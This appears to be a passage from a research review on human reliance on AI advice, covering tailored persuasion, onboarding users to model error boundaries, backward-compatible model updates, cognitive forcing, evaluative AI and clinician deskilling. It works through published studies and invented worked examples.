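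A label given to a user in the first few minutes may also go out of date. Swaroop and colleagues found signs that people who had always seen the AI's advice before answering came to use it differently from people who had seen a mixture of displays. The display a system shows first may therefore change how the user uses its advice.

### The objection that this is steering

All these systems steer people by choosing what to show them based on how they are likely to react. Under the trust rules, a doctor who trusts the AI and a colleague who doubts it would see opposite arguments about the same patient. The supporting arguments were also one-sided, because Srinivasan and Thomason had told GPT-4o to write a convincing case for each answer even if it didn't believe it.

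Adapting explanations to the user is not always manipulation, because these systems aim for accuracy rather than agreement. Buçinca and colleagues' reward counts right answers, whether or not they match the AI's. The trust rules push sceptical users towards the AI and trusting users away from it, whereas a system designed to sell something would push everyone the same way.

Making people more accurate doesn't justify every method. In one of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to win over sceptical users with a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, when it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help, but even if it had made people more accurate, they would have had good reason to feel deceived.

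Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, not their managers, should also set the system's goal and decide which facts about them it may use. An employer could easily misuse a record of which workers dislike thinking hard. A system could also let users ask to see anything it hides, although people with a low need for cognition would seldom ask.

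The appeal to accuracy also fails when a decision has no single right answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) studied such a decision. They point out that since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" that personalise its advice. In their experiment, 240 people ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The evidence supported several rankings, and the researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's choice.

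For some participants, the AI matched its way of speaking to their personality. For others, it framed its arguments to suit their values and circumstances. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The recommended ranking, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring the arguments increased the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% (from 42 to 71 people out of 120). It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise seemed easier to persuade.

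The researchers had assigned the rankings without regard to what would suit each participant, so the same technique would presumably have moved people towards other rankings too. This weakens the defence that tailored arguments are more relevant to each person. Participants noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, so awareness alone did not cancel its effect.

Tailoring made no detectable difference to how people rated the AI on seven measures, including correctness, trust and the quality of its responses. A developer who relied on such ratings could therefore miss tailoring's influence. A better check would be to repeat the experiment on questions with known answers, have the AI argue for a wrong answer half the time, and compare how much tailoring increases acceptance of right and wrong answers.

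## Teaching users in advance where a model fails

The methods described so far change what users see while they decide on a case. A designer can also teach users beforehand which kinds of case the model tends to get wrong. For example, a radiologist who had learned that a model often misses tumours behind the collarbone would look there without needing a warning. The lesson would apply even when the model was 99% confident, so training could help users catch errors that a confidence threshold lets through. But users have to remember the lesson and notice when it applies.

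### Error boundaries

A model's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates cases that get different answers. Users form their own idea of the error boundary, called a mental model, and use it to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), not the 2025 paper of the same title, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested what makes a boundary easy to learn. They call a boundary parsimonious if a short rule describes it. "The model errs on older patients with high blood pressure" describes a more parsimonious boundary than a rule that also includes younger patients with low blood pressure. They call a boundary stochastic if the rule predicts the errors imperfectly, because the model is right about some patients the rule covers or wrong about some it doesn't.

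Participants played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also click a button that gave them the answer but earned them nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random and gave participants no way to learn it, so participants could earn more only by working out when Marvin was wrong, such as on small circles. Each version of the game had 25 participants.

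People scored higher when one pair of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when two pairs were needed. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features. People still improved over time when Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the description and never on others. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of the rest, the share of people choosing correctly stayed close to 50%.

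The payoffs may partly explain that last result. Accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. On objects outside the rule it was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when the boundary was clean, and people lost little by never trusting Marvin. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, so most people may learn error boundaries less well than these results suggest.

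*Beyond Accuracy* recommends that developers consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. It also shows how slowly people learn by trial and error. One player learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter. A clinician learning this way would make those early mistakes on patients.

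### From past cases to lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for things to teach. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect cases that the model did not see in training, with the true answers. Record what people answer alone and how often they use the AI's answer when they have had no lessons. For each case, the better action is to use the AI if it was right and the person was wrong, and otherwise to ignore it.
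2. Turn each case into a vector, a long list of numbers, with a neural network that gives similar cases similar numbers. Add the AI's recommendation to the vector.
3. Search for a region of similar cases in which people should change their habits. A case with vector v is in the region if ‖w ∘ (v − c)‖ < γ, where c is the centre, γ is the radius, and w sets how much each number counts. The software adjusts all three to maximise the number of mistakes that people would avoid by following one rule throughout the region, either "use the AI" or "ignore it". It then looks for another region where a rule would add to the gain.
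4. Describe the region in words. A language model sees 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description. The software finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and asks for a new description.
5. Teach the region. The user solves a case from it with the AI's help and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the recommended action, the accuracy of people and the AI in the region, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

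The third step needs limits, or it would produce unusable regions. In one test, each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, and the same action had to be better for at least 80% of the cases in that region.

The counterexamples in the fourth step correct descriptions that are too broad. For one group of photographs, which showed empty highways at night, the first description mentioned the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic. The software found a busy city street at night that matched it, and after two revisions the description specified an uncongested highway.

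### One region in numbers

Suppose a model looks for traffic lights in 1,000 road images and is right on 92% of them overall, but on only 55% of those taken at night. The figures here are invented.

| Images | Number | Model right | People right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 55 | 75 |
| Day | 900 | 865 | 720 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 795 |

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of whether a region is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the region, here 45 out of 80, or 56%. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the region divided by the number of right ones, here 45/55, or 0.82. Both are high, so "ignore the AI at night" looks like a good lesson.

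The benefit of the lesson depends on what people would do without it. If they would accept every recommendation, the lesson raises the number of right answers at night from 55 to 75 and the team's accuracy from 92% to 94%. If they already ignored the AI on a random half of the night images, they would get about 65 right without the lesson, so it would add only 10. And if people working alone were right on only 50% of night images, the lesson would reduce the number of right answers, even though the coverage and the error ratio would be the same. This is why Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm needs data on people as well as on the model.

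Users also have to apply the lesson to the right images. If they treated 100 gloomy daytime images as night, they would replace a model that is right 96% of the time with their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time, and they would lose 16 of the 20 right answers they had gained.

Finally, the 55% is only an estimate. With 100 night images, its margin of error is about 10 points either way. Software that searches many possible regions will also find some that look bad by chance, so a developer should check each region on new cases before teaching users about it.

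### Whether lessons improve decisions

In an earlier version of this work, participants had to describe the regions themselves. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) reports an experiment in which 150 people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 solved nine teaching examples, saw contrasting cases for each, and wrote a rule such as "AI is good at soccer". They then answered 15 new questions and could hand any to the AI without seeing its answer.

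The 50 people who had the lessons scored 58.2 on a scale that measures how well an answer matches the right one, compared with 57.6 for a group who had no lessons. The group without lessons had an advantage because they could see the AI's answers. Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right rules, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. Knowing the rules may have helped them, but people who write accurate rules may also be more careful in general.

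In the 2023 experiments, everyone who used an AI first saw a card listing its average accuracy and its accuracy on some types of case. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was much more accurate than they were. About 50 people took part in each condition.

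| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests), one of the larger gains from any method covered so far. People with lessons also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image compared with 7.8. Lessons had no effect on the exam questions, probably because GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people, which left few kinds of question on which ignoring it would help. Mozannar and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, which already warned people.

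The "advice on each case" was a message telling users to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell in one of the regions. On the traffic lights, the advice and the lessons had results too close to say which is better, and adding the advice to the lessons brought no benefit. On the exam questions, people who saw only the advice did worse than people who had neither advice nor lessons, though the difference was not significant after correction.

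It is also unclear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised on examples from regions that a different algorithm had found, and got feedback but no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference from the group that got the full lessons could easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may therefore account for much of the benefit.

### Written descriptions of the model's behaviour

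A developer who knows where a model fails can tell users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested statements such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". They showed these statements beside the relevant cases instead of teaching them beforehand, so their experiment tests whether the information helps when users don't have to remember it.

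In one experiment, 225 people each labelled 30 items for one of three tasks, with either no AI, a simulated AI, or the same AI with descriptions. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only three of the ten that had descriptions. People who had the AI with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI, by about 14 percentage points at spotting fake reviews and 8 at identifying birds. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. On satellite images, where people alone were about 90% accurate, neither form of help made a difference.

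The descriptions clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the six groups of described items, which consisted of two woodpecker species. People working alone could tell the woodpeckers apart, but the AI's wrong answers misled them, and adding the description restored their accuracy. On the fake reviews, the improvement over working alone came from the ordinary items, where people relied more on the AI.

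Participants could have done better on the reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI was right on only 20% of them, and there were only two possible labels, so reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. People evidently didn't work this out from the accuracy figure. A plain instruction, such as "for these reviews, choose the opposite", might have worked better. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple, and limited to failures that are common or serious.

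Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers may not be able to fix a known failure right away, because the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find, and fixing one failure often causes others. Describing the failure to users is a stopgap while the developer works on the model.

### Training that changes trust in general

Lessons can also make people more or less willing to accept recommendations of every kind. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and an AI adviser. Those who overestimated their performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial gave people the right answers, explained their mistakes, and showed that the AI's advice could be wrong.

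The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, though the improvement was not statistically significant. But those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed significantly worse. He and colleagues suspect that learning they were better than they had thought made these people feel superior to the AI.

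A debugging exercise had a similar drawback. In *To Err Is AI!*, a master's thesis with the same title as the 2024 paper by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, Bharos (2022) asked 234 people to judge whether reviews were genuine. During the exercise, participants corrected the colours of words the AI had highlighted and got feedback on their corrections. Bharos hoped this would teach people to question each piece of advice, but afterwards they relied on the AI less, and no more appropriately. Seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have put them off, as early mistakes put off the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study.

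The traffic-light lessons instead increased reliance. People who took them clicked "Use AI" on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for people without lessons. These lessons covered both cases where people should use the AI and cases where they should ignore it. Lessons that cover only failures give users no reason to keep trusting the model elsewhere, so it seems sensible to teach strengths and weaknesses together, though none of these experiments isolated the effect of doing so.

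### Failure patterns in language models

People use language models for so many tasks that no short course could cover them. The models' abilities are also uneven in ways that people don't expect. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that experience with ordinary software and human colleagues misleads users about where these models fail.

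Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons about GPT-3.5 had not helped. They first checked whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching, using 4,900 school mathematics problems already sorted by skill. They counted a skill as teachable if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern would still have no guidance on most of the model's errors. If this trend continues in newer models, their errors will be harder to turn into lessons.

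The researchers then tested whether software could find the known patterns, scoring each generated description from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the true pattern. Descriptions that scored 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. For GPT-3.5's errors on mathematics exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues' region-finding method scored 2.40, while simply giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.47. On GPT-4o's own errors in the school problems, both methods scored 3.00.

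So poor descriptions may be one reason the original lessons failed. But the scores rise when a method finds true patterns and don't fall when it adds false ones, and a false pattern could teach users to reject good answers.

Stringham and colleagues also questioned judging lessons by team accuracy, since people who expect the AI to be wrong may still have no better answer. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them Mozannar and colleagues' original descriptions, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting when the AI would fail (p = .0009).

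The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but in a pilot with revised instructions they trusted only two of six participants to have understood the task.

The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, which the descriptions mentioned. But it fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning, apparently because people matched those questions to descriptions that didn't fit. This is the same mistake as treating a gloomy afternoon as night, so practice should probably include cases that seem to belong to a region but don't.

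### Why lessons go stale

A lesson describes one version of a model, and an update can move the errors. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out that users build up their expectations of an AI over many interactions, and argues that updates should remain compatible with them. Suppose the developer of the traffic-light model releases a new version that is better at night but worse in the rain:

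| Images | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at night | 55 | 90 |
| 100 on rainy days | 96 | 60 |
| 800 others | 769 | 790 |
| All 1,000 | 920 | 940 |

The new model is 94% accurate, two points more than the old one. But users who learned to ignore the AI at night and trust it by day will get 75 + 60 + 790 images right, or 92.5%. They got 94% with the old model, so the update has lowered the team's accuracy. If the developer taught them to trust the AI at night and ignore it in the rain, where they are right 80% of the time on their own, they would reach 96%.

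Bansal and colleagues reported this kind of harm in a separate 2019 study, where a more accurate model could lower team performance if it broke users' expectations. They measure a new model's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct cases that it also gets right. Developers can train for compatibility by penalizing new errors on those cases. The overall figure can hide new errors that are concentrated in one region. If the traffic-light model's only new errors are the 36 extra ones in the rain, its compatibility is still 96%. Developers should also calculate compatibility separately for each region that users have learned about.

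The alternative is to update the lessons, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest releasing new descriptions with each new model. A hospital that controls when its software changes can do this, but it is harder for a company whose staff use an outside supplier's language model, because the supplier may change the model before anyone has had time to look for its new failure patterns.

Lessons can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A new camera might make night images clearer, or users might improve enough to outperform the model in regions where they were taught to trust it. People also forget what they were taught. The onboarding experiments tested participants soon after the lessons, so they don't show how much people would remember a month later.

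## When users go back to their own judgement

Warnings, confidence figures and lessons can all make users doubt a recommendation, and they usually then set it aside and decide alone. This raises team accuracy only if users are right more often than the model in those cases, which may not be true even when the recommendation looks likely to be wrong.

In this invented example, a system flags the 100 cases out of 1,000 on which its model is least reliable.

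| Cases | Number | Model right | User right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 900 | 864 | 720 |
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The warnings are accurate, since the model is wrong on 40% of the flagged cases and only 4% of the others. But a user who heeds them and works alone on the flagged cases makes the team worse, with 914 right answers instead of the 924 from accepting every recommendation.

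A user's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of their accuracy on flagged cases, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Designers therefore need to measure users' unaided accuracy on the flagged cases. A user who rechecks a flagged case but keeps the model's recommendation unless they find a clear fault could still be more accurate than the model, if their corrections meet the break-even ratio for team accuracy.

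Explanations may lead people back to their own judgement mainly when the case is easy. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to guess professions from short biographies with an AI's help. They studied 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong, and rated the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI reduced over-reliance on the easy biographies. This benefit disappeared as difficulty rose, and the highlights may have increased over-reliance on the hardest biographies.

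### After seeing the recommendation

The 50 right answers in the example depend on the user deciding alone. Someone who has already seen the recommendation can't quite do that, because it has become the first hypothesis they consider. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that people then fixate on it and look for evidence in its favour without giving other answers enough thought.

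People seem to favour whichever answer comes first, their own or the AI's, especially when they are short of time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments on time pressure. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time stayed closer to it when it was wrong. In the other, people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were more likely to keep their own answer.

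A recommendation can also change how much evidence people need. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme connected some of them. The groups were about equally accurate whether they had no AI, recommendations, or evidence without a recommendation. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, with a criterion (c) 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. Evidence alone did not change the criterion significantly, but people who saw it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

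Benk and Miller may be too harsh in calling this shift a hidden bias. People without AI had a criterion of about 1.2, so they were very reluctant to say a theme was present and must have missed many. The recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The same shift would be more worrying in a forensic analyst deciding whether a suspect matches the evidence, because it would lead to more false accusations. Participants who knew more about such puzzles solved them better, but their criterion was no stricter, though none took part as professional analysts.

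### Saying "I don't know"

If neither the user nor the model is likely to be right, the best response may be to give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose ones that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

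In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, access to AI lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions people declined also fell, from 35% to 1%.

A financial incentive helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. In the first experiment to remind people of these stakes before every question, those with the incentive consulted the AI on 4.5 of six questions, down from 5.3 without it. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%. People with the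 same incentive but no AI declined 41%. At these rates, people with the incentive lost about 6 cents per question when they had AI and about half a cent when they didn't.

These experiments measure only the harm that wrong advice does. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong advice because, when advice is good, following it sensibly is hard to tell apart from uncritical deference. But their participants had no way of knowing that this AI was so bad on these questions. Fok and Weld define appropriate reliance by who can be expected to do better, and by that definition some participants may have behaved reasonably.

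The net effect of AI advice also depends on what people do when the advice is right. Suppose people given right advice on such questions would answer correctly 90% of the time. Accuracy was 9.2% after wrong advice and 27.5% without AI, so access to the AI would raise accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 23% of the questions. Some newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether people would still stop saying "I don't know" if the AI were usually right.

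*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes that included both kinds of advice. The 108 participants answered 20 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The paper doesn't label which of its counts are first answers, so the table below assumes the only interpretation in which wrong advice does harm.

| AI's suggestion | Decisions | Right before | Right after |
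|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 486 | 203 (41.8%) | 128 (26.3%) |
| Right | 1,674 | 1,193 (71.3%) | 1,331 (79.5%) |
| All | 2,160 | 1,396 (64.6%) | 1,459 (67.5%) |

Over all the decisions, the AI raised accuracy by about three percentage points, even though it looks harmful in the first row alone. But people would have scored 77.5% if they had simply copied it.

### Answering first, waiting and reflecting

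A designer can try to protect independent judgement by making people think before they see or accept the AI's recommendation. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One group answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

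The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and the table shows how often people did. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the other two.

| Help | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | 40% |
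| Recommendation and explanation | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| The same, with forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, although people still did much worse than they would have without its advice. It seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. Every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

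People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mainly helps people with a high need for cognition. That was true for the full task of finding the ingredient and its best substitute, but people with a low need for cognition gained almost as much on just finding the ingredient.

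The three methods did not differ significantly, so the choice between them depends mostly on their drawbacks. Asking for an answer first takes effort on every case, and it can make people defend what they said. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who answered first used an AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure were faster and about equally accurate when they saw the recommendation first. A fixed delay wastes time whenever the user would have decided well anyway, which is a reason to limit pauses to moments of high trust.

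Asking users to reflect hasn't worked better so far. In the diabetes experiment, one group had to consider questions the AI generated about its own suggestion. Their accuracy did not improve significantly (p = .30), but the accuracy of a group who saw confidence levels did (p = .004). Chen and colleagues suspect the questions demanded too much effort. With 18 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the questions.

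### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system shows the evidence for and against whichever answer the user chooses to examine, without recommending one. It can also rule out unlikely answers first. In his example, a doctor diagnoses a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the system narrows them to three. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

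Miller argues that this suits the way experts already think, which is to form a hypothesis quickly and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. A display that only supports the model's answer does not help users look for evidence against it.

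Le and colleagues built a version of this for estimating house prices. For each fact x about a house and each price band h, their system calculated a weight of evidence:

woe = ln [P(x given h) / P(x given any other band)]

A positive weight supports the band, and a negative one counts against it. If 90% of high-priced houses and 45% of other houses have air conditioning, its presence has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, in favour of "high". Its absence has a weight of ln (10/55), or −1.70, so lacking air conditioning is stronger evidence than having it. The total for the band is the sum of the weights of all the facts.

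In the experiment, 302 people each judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| Display | Agreed with wrong prediction | Disagreed with right prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Its evidence, recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for every price band | 53.3% | 24.4% |

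Showing evidence for every band made people much less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong, and they took no longer overall. They also became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, with d′ calculated from these figures rising from about 0.3 to 0.6. But they agreed with right predictions less often, by 6.6 percentage points. Even if everyone who stopped agreeing with a wrong prediction had found the right price, the display would reduce accuracy for any model that is right more than about 76% of the time.

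The most serious objection to evaluative AI is that it withholds the model's best guess from people who may have no way to make a better one. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 clinicians who treat injured children. Under time pressure, the clinicians listened to 12 simulated cases and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that summarised the patient's condition did not significantly improve their decisions compared with no AI (odds ratio 1.26, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.98). The same display with a recommendation at the end did improve them significantly (1.80, 1.21 to 2.70), even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

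This supports recommendations less than it seems to. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other (p = .15). Clinicians also made most of their final choices before any recommendation appeared, and those early choices were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with the summary alone. After a correct recommendation, they corrected a wrong answer in only 15 of 306 decisions. Much of the difference must therefore have had another cause, possibly chance.

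The model still influences people when its recommendation is hidden. For one house, Le and colleagues' system showed only favourable evidence for "medium" and strong evidence against the right answer, "high". In a follow-up in which 95 people explained their choices, everyone who saw this display chose "medium". Miller himself points out that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. He recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore.

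### Expertise and its loss

Even professionals may not be able to safely go back to their own judgement. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognised effort rather than talent. Working alone, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online workers 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

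The tutors nevertheless trusted themselves more. When they saw only the AI's verdict, which was right 80% of the time, they followed it in 66% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 75.5% for the online workers. But their overall accuracy implies that they also accepted fewer of its right verdicts, about 79% compared with 87%. The tutors were right 70.3% of the time and the online workers 74.2%, both less often than the AI. These tutors were 22 years old on average, so the result may not hold for people with decades of practice, but it suggests that designers should test users' accuracy instead of inferring it from their training.

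Even experts might lose skill if they rely on an AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A change in the mix of patients or the time of year could also have contributed.

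A longer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. This table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
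|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse after having the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The two ranges overlap, so the Norwegian figures don't rule out a modest loss. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, and people who rely very little on a tool stand to lose little skill from using it. Neither study had a comparison group that never used AI.

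An organisation that expects its staff to take over when the model is unsure should therefore keep checking how well they judge cases without it. Making them answer before they see the model's recommendation may not be enough to maintain their skills. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition in which people learned from an AI's explanations only when they weren't shown its recommendation. Those who decided first and then saw the recommendation learned nothing.

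### When the model is more accurate than the user

If the user is no more accurate than the model on the flagged cases, the warning should lead to something other than the user's unaided judgement, such as a second person's opinion. Ideally that person is known to be accurate on cases of that kind, as a specialist might be. Another person with the same level of skill may not help. Suppose a two-option decision goes to a majority vote between the model and two people, who all make mistakes independently. If the model is right 60% of the time and each person 55%, the majority is right 60% of the time, which is no better than the model alone. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority reaches 65%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to find the same cases difficult. In Berger and colleagues' arrangement, a second person settles disagreements between the first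 person and the AI without seeing either answer, so the extra work is limited to those cases.

Another option is an independent check, such as a laboratory test or a search of the original records. Going back to the 100 flagged cases, suppose that a check passes 95% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones:

| Model's answer | Number | Passes check | Fails check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 57 | 3 |
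| Wrong | 40 | 8 | 32 |

The model is right on only 3 of the 35 cases that fail the check, or 9%, so the user can do better on them without being very accurate. If the user gets half of those 35 right, the team gets 74.5 of the flagged cases right, compared with 60 for the model alone and 50 for the user alone. The check makes it worthwhile to go back to the user's judgement, which it wasn't before. But the check must be able to fail when the model is wrong. Asking the same model again, for example, would pass many of the mistakes it makes consistently.

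The last option is to decide in advance who handles each kind of case. A case goes to the person if people's past accuracy on similar cases, minus an allowance for the cost of their time, is higher than the model's. Suppose a model reads 96% of ordinary scans correctly and 70% of scans taken after surgery, while a radiologist reads 90% and 85%. If 900 of 1,000 scans are ordinary, the model alone would get 934 right and the radiologist 895. Giving the radiologist only the scans taken after surgery would get 949 right. The radiologist doesn't see a recommendation for those scans, so it can't influence their reading. When Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule like this to their puzzle data, it also did better than the students' own choices about when to follow the AI.

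Such a rule needs enough recent data on both the model and the radiologist. If the 70% and 85% each came from a separate sample of 100 scans, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The figures also change as the model is updated and the radiologist gains or loses practice. To keep them current, a hospital could have the model and the radiologist independently assess a random sample of all its scans. That would also show how many of the model's errors on ordinary scans a radiologist would have caught, which would otherwise stay hidden under the rule. Where the law or professional duty requires a person to make every decision, the rule can only determine which cases get a full independent reading and which get a quick review.
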